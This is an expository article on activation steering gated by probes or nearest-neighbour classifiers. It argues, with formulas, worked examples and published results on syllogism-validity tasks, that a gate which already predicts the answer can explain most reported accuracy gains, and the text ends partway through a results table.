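# Activation steering gated by a classifier that already solves the task

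## How steering with a gate works

Activation steering changes a large language model's output by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. The simplest methods make the same change on every input. Others first run a small classifier on the activations and use its prediction to decide whether and how to change them. Sometimes the classifier predicts the same answer that researchers then score the model on. A rise in accuracy may then come from the steering or from the classifier, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

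### Activations and steering vectors

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, or "hidden state" in many papers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta often used in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Every layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so an activation halfway up the stack is a running sum of what the layers below have computed. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the top.

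Steering adds a second vector to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction that changes the output in an intended way, and the number α sets the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The remaining layers then use h′ instead of h.

The commonest recipe for v is a difference of means. One runs the model on examples of the wanted behaviour and averages the activations (μ₊), does the same for the unwanted behaviour (μ₋), and subtracts:

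v = μ₊ − μ₋

Whatever the two groups share cancels out, and what remains should be the property that separates them. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed the vector from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair is the same two-option question, ending once with the letter "A" and once with "B", and the activations come from the letter's position.

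The results varied by behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy (flattery of the user's opinions) barely worked. Adding it lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. Larger multipliers also made the model's free text worse.

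All of this is static steering, which applies the same vector at the same strength to every input. *IDEEA* (2026) identifies this uniformity as its central limitation. The same steering can be too weak to correct the model's response to one input and strong enough to spoil its response to another that it would have handled well.

### Probes and nearest-neighbour lookups

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from a model's activations without changing them. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·h. A logistic function turns this score into a probability. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), for example, a probe takes an activation that the model computes before its first token of reasoning and predicts whether the model will use a tool. A probability of 0.5 or more counts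 as a yes.

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) lookup does the same job without learning any weights. It stores the activations of labelled examples, perhaps a few thousand. For a new input, it finds the k stored activations most similar to the input's own, typically by the angle between the vectors, and takes a majority vote of their labels. kNN can follow boundaries that are too irregular for a linear probe. If the new input closely resembles a stored example, the lookup can amount to finding a near-duplicate.

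A linear probe has a direction of its own, w, and some methods steer with it. But the direction that best detects a property need not be the one that best changes it. A difference of means ignores how widely examples of the same class scatter, whereas a good detector has to discount the directions in which they scatter most. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a range of directions between these two extremes:

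w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ measures the scatter within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much the scatter counts. A small λ gives a detector, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means. Each direction was tested as a probe and as a steering vector in three models, for truthfulness and for sentiment. To keep the comparison fair, steering strengths were chosen so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Steering worked better with directions nearer the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. A method's classifier and its steering vector are therefore separate parts, even when both come from the same data, and a good classifier does not guarantee a good vector.

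### Building a gated intervention

The gate is the part of an intervention that reads activations and sets whether, which way or how strongly to steer. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write the steered activation as

h′ = h + α g(h) v

where g(h), the gate's output, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the model runs as usual, and at 1 it gets the full push. If g(h) can also be −1, the gate picks the direction too. Static steering is the case in which g(h) equals 1 on every input.

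Suppose the task is to say whether a text message is spam, and the model answers "yes" or "no". The work goes in this order:

1. Collect labelled activations. Run the model on several hundred messages, save one activation for each, and attach a label. The label might be "spam" or "not spam", or it might record whether the model answered correctly.
2. Fit the gate. Train a probe on the saved activations and labels, or keep them for a kNN vote.
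3. Fit the vector. Split saved activations into two groups and subtract the means. This split need not follow the gate's labels.
4. Read the gate. Run the model on a new message up to the chosen layer and compute g(h).
5. Steer. Add αg(h)v and let the remaining layers run.
6. Score. Compare the model's output with the correct answer.

An experimenter can use the same kind of label in steps 2 and 6. In that case, the gate has learned the task from labelled examples that the unsteered model never received.

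In step 2, a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly by fitting noise, because activations have thousands of dimensions and training sets often have far fewer examples. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, and therefore compress the activations before fitting the gate. A gate's accuracy means little unless it is measured on examples outside the training set.

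### What a gate sets and what it predicts

The simplest gate turns steering on or off. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses one to make a model refuse some classes of request and answer the rest. A gate can instead set the sign of α, and so the direction of steering. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a kNN vote determines the sign for each logic problem.

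The gate can also set the steering strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use the probe's probability as g(h), so a token with a 0.1 probability of being toxic gets a tenth of the full push. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) computes the strength as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, plus a constant. The weights come from training the steered model to predict text while everything else stays frozen. If the weights are all zero, the strength is fixed at the constant.

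What the gate predicts is a separate choice. It may predict what kind of input this is: toxic, medical, written in German. It may predict whether the model is about to make a mistake, as in the work of Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*. They fit a linear estimate of the model's error, w·h, and make the smallest change to the activation that brings the estimate down to a threshold τ:

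change = ((τ − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w if w·h > τ, and no change otherwise

A single probe thus supplies the switch, the strength and the direction.

Finally, the gate may predict the answer. An answer-reading gate is one whose prediction is, or fixes, the answer on which researchers score the model. A learned strength of the kind just described comes with no named label, so whether it reads the answer depends on the text that trained it. Such gates can certainly help where there is no correct answer to read. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports scores, out of 100, for steering the model Mistral-7B to reason step by step in nine languages. Static steering averaged 77.9 and learned strengths 92.5, with a jump from 27.1 to 95.2 in Japanese. (A plain written instruction averaged 98.3.)

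### A yes/no example

In this example, half of 100 messages are spam, and both the spam and the non-spam are split equally between German and English. The unsteered model classifies 60 messages correctly, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the four groups. Adding v pushes the output towards "yes", adding −v pushes it towards "no", and α is large enough that the push always determines the output. Each gate in the table answers its own question correctly for 90 of the 100 messages, also with evenly spread mistakes.

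| The gate predicts | The intervention | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| (no gate) | None | 60 |
| Whether the message is in German | Push to "yes" if German | 55 |
| Whether the message is spam | Push to "yes" if spam, otherwise leave alone | 75 |
| Whether the message is spam | Push to "yes" if spam, to "no" if not | 90 |
| Whether the model will err | Push to "yes" on each predicted error | 75 |
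| Whether the model will err | Push against the model's own answer on each predicted error | 90 |

The language gate is as accurate as the other gates, but steering with it lowers accuracy on the spam task, because in this dataset an input's language doesn't help predict whether it is spam. If steering with such a gate did raise accuracy, the gate could only have contributed by selecting inputs on which the vector helps.

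When the spam gate sets the sign, the steered model scores 90 because the gate scores 90. The model's score of 60 without steering does not affect this result. A model that started at 50 or 10 would also end at 90, as would a program that printed the gate's prediction without running the remaining layers.

The error gate can also reveal the answer to a yes/no question, though less obviously. If the model will answer "yes" and be wrong, the correct answer is "no". The gate flags 36 of the 40 mistakes and 6 of the 60 correct answers, so reversing every flagged answer gives 54 + 36 = 90 correct answers. Even the crude push to "yes" gets about 21 of the 42 flagged messages right, while the model alone got 6. With four answer options, a predicted error rules out only one, and pushing to one of the other three at random gives 54 + 12 = 66 correct answers.

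Hedström and colleagues report the share of the missing accuracy that steering recovers. In the best cases, the share reached 0.87 on a two-answer spam task, but it was zero for most models on exam questions with four options. They attribute the difficulty to overlapping classes, task complexity and the number of labels. Their scores roughly fit the arithmetic above, but they fit this explanation equally well.

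A correlation in the data can also make an otherwise harmless gate predict the answer. If 45 of the 50 German messages had been spam, a gate that detected German would have largely predicted whether a message was spam, though nobody had trained it to.

The example relies on a vector that moves the answer word regardless of what the question means, and difference-of-means vectors can behave this way. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions in which A stood for taboo behaviour, B for normal and C for expected. They froze the vectors, reassigned the letters and scored the same items again. Under the original letters, steering raised the target answer over its rival by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. After one reassignment, it still raised the old target letter over the old rival letter by 3.00, but it moved the intended meaning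 by −0.33, slightly in the wrong direction. On a different dataset, of everyday moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. A steering vector's label is therefore weak evidence of what the vector changes.

### Three readings of a gain in accuracy

Suppose a method with an answer-reading gate raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 90%. The method may just be acting as a classifier, with the gate solving the task and the vector only carrying the gate's prediction to the output. If so, the steered model should be about as accurate as the gate alone and make the same mistakes, and any other vector that changes the answer word should work just as well.

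A second interpretation is that the model's activation already encodes the right answer, which is why a small probe can find it, but some bias keeps the answer out of the output until steering counteracts that bias. If so, the choice of steering vector should matter a great deal, and the steered model should sometimes be right where the gate is wrong. It should also be possible to recover the answer without training a classifier on labelled examples of the task.

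It may not matter to a user which component deserves the credit, since the gate, vector and model run together and only their joint performance counts. Fereidouni and colleagues judge steering methods this way, by how much unwanted behaviour they remove for a given loss of ability. Their best combination cut one model's toxic continuations from 6.52% to 0.48%, which a gate could not have done alone because it doesn't write text. On a yes/no task, a gate can give the answer by itself, so under this third reading the gain is worth having only if the full system beats the gate on accuracy or on something else the user values.

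## What steering can add to a gate, in theory

On a yes/no task, a steered model beats its own gate only if it gets more inputs right where the gate is wrong than it gets wrong where the gate is right.

### Splitting the accuracy

Gate accuracy, A_g, is how often the gate's own prediction is right, with no steering and no model output. Steering efficiency, e, is the share of inputs with a correct gate on which the steered model also gives the right answer. Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, introduced this measure to separate the quality of the steering from the quality of the gate. The error-copy rate, c, covers the remaining inputs: it is the share of inputs with a wrong gate on which the steered model repeats the gate's mistake. When there are only two answers, a model that doesn't repeat a wrong answer must give the right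 one. Steered accuracy, A_s, is therefore

A_s = e·A_g + (1 − c)(1 − A_g)

Suppose the gate is right on 90 of 100 inputs. The steered model gets 88 of those 90 right and avoids 4 of the gate's 10 mistakes. Then e is 88/90, or about 0.98, and c is 6/10, or 0.6.

| | Steered model right | Steered model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Gate wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

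Steering beats the gate here by two points. In general it does so only if

(1 − c)(1 − A_g) > (1 − e)A_g

which is a demanding condition when the gate is good. With a 90% gate, the steered model has to depart from wrong predictions at more than nine times the rate at which it departs from right ones. With a 97% gate the ratio is about 32, and even perfect steering could add only three points.

The gate caps the accuracy of the method, as Maraia and colleagues write, if c equals 1, meaning that the model copies every mistake the gate makes. If c is lower, the steered model can be more accurate than the gate. Efficiency doesn't show which case applies, because a program that printed the gate's prediction would have an efficiency of 100%. The figures near 100% that they report for their simplest vectors show that steering reliably changes the answer, but not whether it adds anything to the gate.

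Nor do the two accuracies settle it. A score of 92 with a 90% gate could come from 90 + 2 correct answers or from 82 + 10. One more count is enough: R, the share of inputs on which the steered model and the gate give the same answer. Since R = e·A_g + c(1 − A_g), adding the two equations gives

e = (A_s + A_g + R − 1) / (2A_g)

and c follows. In the example R is 0.94. An experimenter who has saved both sets of predictions can compute it without running the model again.

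The comparison also needs more data than you might expect from the headline numbers, because only the disagreements count. The steered model is right on four of the six in the example. If each disagreement were a coin toss, it would be right on at least four about 34% of the time. With 1,000 inputs and the same proportions, it would be right on 40 of 60, and chance would produce a result that good less than 1% of the time.

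### Steering as a weighted vote

Whether a steered model departs from its gate on a given input depends on how strongly the model already leans the other way. Before it picks a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The margin for "yes" is

m = logit(yes) − logit(no)

and the unsteered model answers "yes" when m is positive. Steering research already uses this quantity. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, plots the average margin for the wanted answer against steering strength, and takes the slope of the best straight line as its measure of steerability.

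A straight line is what the simplest theory predicts. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a model with no further layers between the steered activation and the output. Each token has its own output vector u, and its logit is the product u·h. If the gate g is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", steering changes the margin to

m′ = (u_yes − u_no)·(h + gαv) = m + gb, where b = α(u_yes − u_no)·v

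The push b does not depend on the input, so steering is a weighted vote in which the gate's weight is always b and the model's weight is the size of its margin m. The output is "yes" when m + gb is positive, where g is +1 if the gate predicts "yes" and −1 if it predicts "no". It differs from the gate's prediction only when the model's margin favors the other answer by more than b.

Real language models have many layers after the steered one, but several findings suggest that this is a fair first approximation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, while varying the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt. The paper's formula makes the log-odds of the persona's answer (the logarithm of its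 probability divided by that of the alternative) the sum of a constant, a term for the examples and a term proportional to steering strength. With two answers, the log-odds equal the margin. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across five personas.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) supports the expression for b more directly. It concludes that a vector works when its product with the output vectors gives the target token a high score. A measure of this predicted how concepts ranked in steerability, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The choice of layer may matter less than expected. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors added at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B mostly produced similar average shifts at the final layer. Only a vector added at the final layer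 itself produced a clearly different shift.

In this account, a single number, b, controls both efficiency and error-copying. At b = 0 the gate has no influence. As b grows, the output follows the gate on more inputs, including those where the gate is wrong, so e and c rise together. Once b exceeds the model's largest margin, the steered model always follows the gate. Steering can improve on the gate only between these extremes, and only if the model is mostly right when it disagrees with the gate by its largest margins.

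Some methods also reduce how much the model's own margin counts. Maraia and colleagues' simplest vector moves an activation a fraction α of the way towards the average activation of the class that the gate predicts. In the linear account, the margin becomes (1 − α)m + αm_g, where m is the model's own margin and m_g is the margin at that class average, so the model's own margin has no effect when α = 1.

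### The same vote without a steering vector

Adding gb to the logit for "yes" also turns m into m + gb. This takes one line of code after the model has run, and requires no steering vector or choice of layer. If the linear account holds exactly, the two procedures give the same answer on every input. So when a steered model beats its gate, the result shows that the model and gate are worth combining, but not that activation steering is a good way to combine them. To show that, the steered model would have to beat the best vote that can be built from the margin and the gate's prediction.

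*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) starts from a 1982 result of Nitzan and Paroush. If voters on a yes/no question err independently, and voter i is right with probability p_i, the best rule weights each vote by log(p_i/(1 − p_i)). A gate that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a model that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. With only two voters, the one with the larger weight always decides the result, so a vote that uses only their yes/no answers can never improve on the gate.

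Any improvement has to come from the margin, which varies from input to input. Suppose the model's margins are calibrated, meaning that it is right 95% of the time when its stated probability is 95%. If its errors are also independent of the gate's, and the gate errs equally often on both classes, the best rule is to answer "yes" when

m + g·log(A_g/(1 − A_g)) > 0

For a 90% gate this sets b to 2.20, and the model's answer prevails only when its probability is above 90%. For example, suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 inputs. On 20 of the inputs it gives its answer a probability of 95% and gets 19 right, and on the other 80 it does barely better than chance. The best vote follows the model on the 20 and the gate on the 80, and gets 19 + 72 = 91 right, so a weak model adds very little to an accurate gate. If steering raised this model's score to 97, voting would not explain the result,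 which would be strong evidence that steering has a real effect on the model's computation.

Independence is a doubtful assumption here, since the gate reads the model's own activations and may fail on the same inputs as the model. Berend and Kontorovich call it the only truly restrictive assumption in the theory. An experimenter can avoid it by fitting a logistic regression to the model's margin and the probe's score, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) gives a more structured method for combining a person's bare label with a classifier's probabilities. It estimates how often the person gives each label for each true answer, calibrates the classifier's probabilities, and multiplies the two together. With a gate in place of the person, the method would also handle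 gates that err more often on "yes" than on "no". *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives a corresponding weight for K answers, log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), for voters who spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

These baselines use labelled data, but so does the gate. Most steering methods also use labelled examples to choose α, which serves the same purpose as choosing b.

### Gates that predict an error

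With two answers, as in the spam example, reversing every answer that an error-predicting gate flags turns it into a gate that predicts the answer. Let a be the model's accuracy without steering, t the share of its errors that the gate flags, and f the share of its right answers that the gate flags by mistake. Reversing the flagged answers gives an accuracy of

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)t

Suppose a model is 70% accurate, and a gate flags 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the gate flags 32, of which 18 are wrong. Reversing all 32 corrects 18 answers and spoils 14, so the number of right answers rises from 70 to 74. Reversal improves accuracy only if more than half of the flagged answers are wrong, and here 56% are.

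The model and the gate together thus form a new classifier with 74% accuracy. The gate's predictions of "right" or "wrong" are correct exactly as often, so A_g is the same whether one counts errors or answers. Conversely, any classifier that predicts the answer becomes an error predictor once one compares its prediction with the model's output. On a yes/no task, a steering method should therefore have to beat the score of plain reversal, whether its gate predicts errors or answers.

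Hedström and colleagues don't include reversal in their main comparison. They compare their method with the unsteered model, a prompt that ends "Think before you answer", difference-of-means vectors, and the weights of probes as fixed vectors. Their method does carry a statistical guarantee. It tries K thresholds on N labelled examples, and steers only if the best threshold improves accuracy by more than

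√(log(2K/δ) / 2N)

where δ is the accepted risk of a false improvement. With ten thresholds, a δ of 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the gain has to exceed about six points. Some of the zeros among their results may therefore reflect a strict safety check that switched steering off, and not a push that had no effect. The guarantee concerns the improvement over the unsteered model. Since the formula uses nothing but accuracies, a method that reversed flagged answers could earn the same guarantee.

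In the linear account, reversal even has an advantage. The method of Hedström and colleagues always pushes against the same probe direction, w, by a varying amount. In a model without later layers, this moves the margin the same way on every steered input, say towards "no", so it can correct a wrong "yes" but not a wrong "no". Reversal corrects both. A one-way push is enough for a model that answers "yes" far too often, and counting the corrected answers by type would show whether the gains come from correcting wrong "yes" answers.

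Research on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answers, ran into a similar problem. Earlier studies used the correct labels to decide when the model should stop revising, and an error-predicting gate is a noisy version of those labels. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) repeated this setup and then removed the labels. On one of its three benchmarks, GPT-3.5 started at 75.8% accuracy, which rose to 89.7% with the labels but dropped to 38.1% after one round of revision without them. The paper concludes that gains with correct labels don't necessarily show an ability to self-correct.

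### How much a gate can tell the model

The steering vector is the same for every input, so it holds no information about any particular one. Any input-specific information in the steering comes from the gate, and a gate that switches steering on or off, or sets its sign, supplies one bit.

One bit is enough to answer a yes/no question, but not a question with four options. If the four are equally likely, a guess is right 25% of the time, and a one-bit hint can at best raise this to 50%, by narrowing the options to two. *Distributed Storage for Data Security* (2014), an information theory paper, proves a related limit: a hint with n possible values can cut the average number of guesses needed to find the answer by at most a factor of n. Without a hint, finding one of four equally likely options takes 2.5 guesses on average. One bit can't bring this below 1.25, and the average would have to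 be 1 for the first guess to always be right.

The rest has to come from the model. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 four-option questions right, and a perfect gate flags the 60 errors. Choosing at random among the other three options adds 20 correct answers, for a total of 60. If the model's second choice is right on 35 of the flagged questions, taking the second choice gives 75. The additional 15 come from the model's own ranking of the options, which a one-bit gate could not have supplied. (They still don't require a steering vector, since one can read the second choice off the logits.)

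The case for steering is much stronger for longer outputs. A gate that makes one binary decision per input can only select between two paragraphs that the model might write. If that decision turns a bad explanation into a good one, the content of the explanation came from the model. This reasoning doesn't extend to every gate, because one that acts again at every token can supply a new bit each time, and one that sets a graded strength can supply more than one bit at once.

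A different limit concerns where the gate's knowledge can come from. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on a variable can increase what it reveals about something else:

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The activation is a function of the text, and the gate's prediction is a function of the activation. So the gate's prediction can't contain more information about the answer than the activation does, and the activation can't contain more than the text.

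The gate may still add information, because the theorem describes an ideal reader who already knows how texts and answers go together, whereas a real classifier has to learn this from examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define a version of mutual information for a reader with limited data. Under this definition the inequality fails, processing can make the answer easier to extract, and more labelled data can add information. More input can also hurt. With very few examples, their probe overfitted to the large activations of the language model BERT and got less information from them than from a simple probability distribution over the classes. *Conditional probing* (2021) likewise counts a representation as useful when it makes a label easier to extract, even though the label could already be recovered from the sentence.

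The new information in a gate comes from its labelled training set. Five hundred yes/no labels contain at most 500 bits, far less than a language model learns in training, but they concern exactly the task on which researchers score the model. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a gate's accuracy comes from those labels and how much comes from an answer the model had already computed.

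### Where the linear account fails

The accuracy formula holds however steering works, provided that every output is one of the two answers. Maraia and colleagues report accuracy as the mean over four categories of problem, in which case A_g, e and c need the same weighting or the two sides of the formula won't match. A steered model also sometimes gives no usable answer. If this happens on a share u of the inputs where the gate is wrong, the second term shrinks to (1 − c − u)(1 − A_g). In one test by Hedström and colleagues, fixed steering with a probe's weights reduced a small Llama model's accuracy on yes/no questions to zero when they looked for the answer in the generated text. Even a model that always said "yes" would normally get some questions right, so the most likely explanation is that it stopped giving valid answers. When they instead compared the scores for the valid answers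 at the end of the prompt, the same method recovered about half of the missing accuracy.

Treating steering as a fixed vote, which adds b or −b to the margin, is an approximation that can fail. In a real transformer, later layers transform the added vector and a normalisation step rescales the result, so b can differ from one input to the next. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many inputs, which can hide such differences. An experimenter can check for them by running each input with and without steering and subtracting one margin from the other, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does. If the difference is always b or −b, the steering is a fixed vote. If the shift is systematically larger where the gate is right than where it is wrong, the steered model is doing something that a constant added to the logits could not.

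Strong steering also breaks the approximation. Bigelow and colleagues found the expected pattern only for strengths between −3 and 3 with three of their personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 with the other two. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the strength grows without limit, a transformer's output ceases to depend on the prompt and depends only on the steering vector and its sign. If the vector favours "yes" and its negative favours "no", the output then always matches the gate's decision. But a third token may become more likely than either. In their experiments on eleven models, the probability of most tokens related to the steered concept rose and then fell as strength increased, and in some cases punctuation marks became the most likely output. The model could then output punctuation even if the margin between "yes" and "no" were large.

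When a method steers at several layers, a gate at layer 20 reads activations that steering at layer 10 has already changed, so its predictions may differ from those it would make on the unsteered model. Hedström and colleagues intervene at every layer and token position. For a method like theirs, A_g has to come from a separate run without steering, and it is worth reporting how often steering changes the gate's prediction.

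If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the margin is no longer fixed. Steering at the start can change the first sentence and therefore everything the model computes afterwards, so the final margin may reflect an argument that the unsteered model never wrote. The gate's own accuracy is still the correct baseline, but adding a constant to the final logits no longer reproduces the effect of steering.

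## Studies of syllogisms, where the gate predicts the answer

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, for example "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; therefore all apples are fruits." It is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not the statements are true. The model has to answer "valid" or "invalid", so a gate that predicts validity is an answer-reading gate. Two studies that share an author used such a gate to steer models. The later one also reports the gate's accuracy, which makes a direct comparison possible.

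### Measuring the content effect

Language models, like people, tend to accept or reject an argument based on whether its conclusion is believable. The resulting gap in accuracy is called the content effect. To study it, Valentino and colleagues generated about 16,000 syllogisms by filling 24 logical forms with nouns from WordNet, a database that records which nouns name subtypes of others. Validity and believability vary separately in these syllogisms. For example, "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; therefore some apples are institutions" is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion. "All apples are edible fruits; all apples are fruits; therefore all edible fruits are fruits" is invalid, although its conclusion is believable.

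Both studies measure the content effect by averaging two gaps. VP is the accuracy on valid arguments with plausible conclusions, VI the accuracy on valid arguments with implausible ones, and IP and II are the same for invalid arguments. As Maraia and colleagues write it out:

cross = |(VP + IP)/2 − (VI + II)/2|

within = (|VP − IP| + |II − VI|)/2

content effect = (cross + within)/2

A model that judges by believability alone gets VP = II = 100 and VI = IP = 0, which gives a content effect of 50. But a model that answers "valid" every time, and so ignores the content completely, gets VP = VI = 100 and IP = II = 0, and its content effect is also 50. A fall in this measure may therefore only mean that steering has cured a habit of giving one answer too often. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use a formula that separates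 the two cases:

content effect = ½[(VP − VI) + (II − IP)]

With accuracies written as fractions, this gives 1 for the model that goes by believability and 0 for the one that always says "valid".

The two steering studies also divide accuracy by the content effect and treat the ratio as their main result, but accuracy alone is a safer measure of what steering achieved. The ratio grows without bound as the content effect approaches zero. For Qwen 2.5 7B, static steering raised accuracy from 88.85% to 89.90%, while the ratio rose from 16 to 94. Some of the published ratios are also impossible, such as the one for Llama 3.1 8B on Bengali problems, which implies a content effect of about 255 percentage points.

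### Setting the sign with a predicted answer

The steering vector of Valentino and colleagues is the average activation on training problems that the model judged correctly minus the average on those it got wrong. They describe a training set and a test set of 2,400 problems each. They steered at the last token, around the third quarter of the layers, and looked for the best fixed α between −3 and 3 for each of eight models. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, improved from 58.17% to 73.56%. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the best α was zero.

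They then plotted accuracy on valid and invalid arguments separately. A negative α generally helped on valid arguments and a positive α on invalid ones. So a vector meant to separate right answers from wrong ones was pushing the model towards the answer "invalid". This can happen when a model says "valid" too often. Suppose it says so for all 50 valid arguments and for 20 of 50 invalid ones. Then 30 of its 80 right answers are "invalid", but none of its 20 wrong answers are, so the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers points towards "invalid".

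A vector like this can correct any mistake if α has the right sign, but the right sign depends on the correct answer. Valentino and colleagues therefore added a gate to predict it. They started from CAST (conditional activation steering), the method of Lee and colleagues, in which a condition vector determines whether to add a second vector that makes the model refuse. In the adapted version there are two condition vectors, ψ_valid and ψ_invalid, which summarise the activations of valid and invalid training arguments, for instance by averaging them. The gate compares an activation h with each. Their similarity formula simplifies to

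s(h, ψ) = |h·ψ| / (‖h‖ ‖ψ‖)

and the steered activation is

h′ = h − αv if s(h, ψ_valid) > s(h, ψ_invalid), and h′ = h + αv otherwise

An average discards a lot of detail, so they also built K-CAST, which replaces the condition vectors with a kNN vote. With a label yⱼ of +1 for each valid neighbour and −1 for each invalid one, the vote and the steered activation are

ŷ = sign(Σ yⱼ), h′ = h − ŷαv

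Both gates learn from the correct labels, not the model's own answers. Valentino and colleagues report results for the two models that static steering had not helped.

| Model | Unsteered | CAST | K-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.79% | 81.04% | 92.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.29% | 85.86% | 85.28% |

The study's headline result is the increase of almost 15 points for Llama. CAST and K-CAST use the same kind of steering vector and differ in their gates. CAST gained only 3 points and K-CAST gained 12 more than that, so most of the improvement depended on a better predictor of validity.

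Valentino and colleagues report neither k nor the accuracy of the kNN vote, so we can't tell whether the steered model was more accurate than the vote that gated it. If the vote was right on 95% of the test problems, the steered model was less accurate. If the vote was right on 90%, the steered model must have correctly answered at least 26% of the problems the vote got wrong. If the vote was right on 80%, that share rises to at least 63%, which is conceivable because the unsteered model was right on 78% of all problems.

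The same missing number makes Qwen's result ambiguous. A vote with 95% accuracy would mean that steering failed to get correct predictions into the output. A vote with 85% accuracy would mean that steering might have passed on every prediction faithfully, to no benefit. The half-point difference between CAST and K-CAST on this model amounts to about 14 of 2,400 problems and could easily be chance. (The test set may have been smaller still, because nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of 1/1,040 and many can't be multiples of 1/2,400.)

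Valentino and colleagues also tested for side effects, but only with static steering. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 24.29 to 24.77 for Llama 3.2 1B in English. On ProntoQA, a set of deduction problems with more premises, accuracy rose by 4 points for the same model but fell by 10 for Gemma 2 9B. We can infer little about K-CAST from these results, because its gate would have to classify text that isn't a syllogism as valid or invalid.

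### A probe that outscores the models it steers

Maraia and colleagues measured their gate, a logistic-regression probe for validity fitted on English activations only. They translated the English syllogisms into nine other languages and used 70% of the data for training and 30% for evaluation. The probe's prediction g selects one transformation for arguments the probe classifies as valid and another for the rest.

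The simplest transformation is centroid steering. A centroid C_g is the average activation of the training problems in class g that the model answered correctly, and steering moves the activation towards it:

h′ = h + α(C_g − h)

Maraia and colleagues set α to 1, which reduces the formula to h′ = C_g. The probe selects one of two stored vectors, which completely replaces the activation. The new activation keeps no information about the particular syllogism except the probe's yes or no. If the replacement affects only the last token, later layers can still attend to the words of the problem, so the output isn't strictly fixed, though it is hard to design a steering method that comes closer to printing the probe's prediction.

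Two learned variants keep more of the input. They blend the activation with a predicted target ĥ:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αĥ, with α = 0.85

The target is an estimate of the activation the model would have computed for the same syllogism with letters in place of nouns ("all X are Y"). Maraia and colleagues trained a separate network for each class on pairs of worded and abstract syllogisms. The feed-forward variant predicts the target's direction and length separately. The rotational variant compresses the activation to 128 numbers, rotates and shifts them, and expands them back. Maraia and colleagues avoided α = 1 with these networks because it would completely overwrite the last token's activation, as their centroid method does.

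The table shows their probe accuracies next to their steered accuracies, which they published separately. "Others" is the average over the nine other languages, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Language | Unsteered | Probe alone | Centroid | Feed-forward | Rotational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | English | 78.06 | 97.34 | 97.30 | 96.87 | 97.16 |
| | Others | 65.27 | 87.08 | 83.43 | 83.81 | 83.65 |
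| Gemma 2 9B | English | 72.70 | 97.37 | 89.63 | 81.99 | 79.63 |
| | Others | 67.35 | 91.67 | 82.30 | 76.53 | 75.24 |
| Mistral 7B | English | 63.95 | 93.20 | 92.45 | 88.89 | 84.08 |
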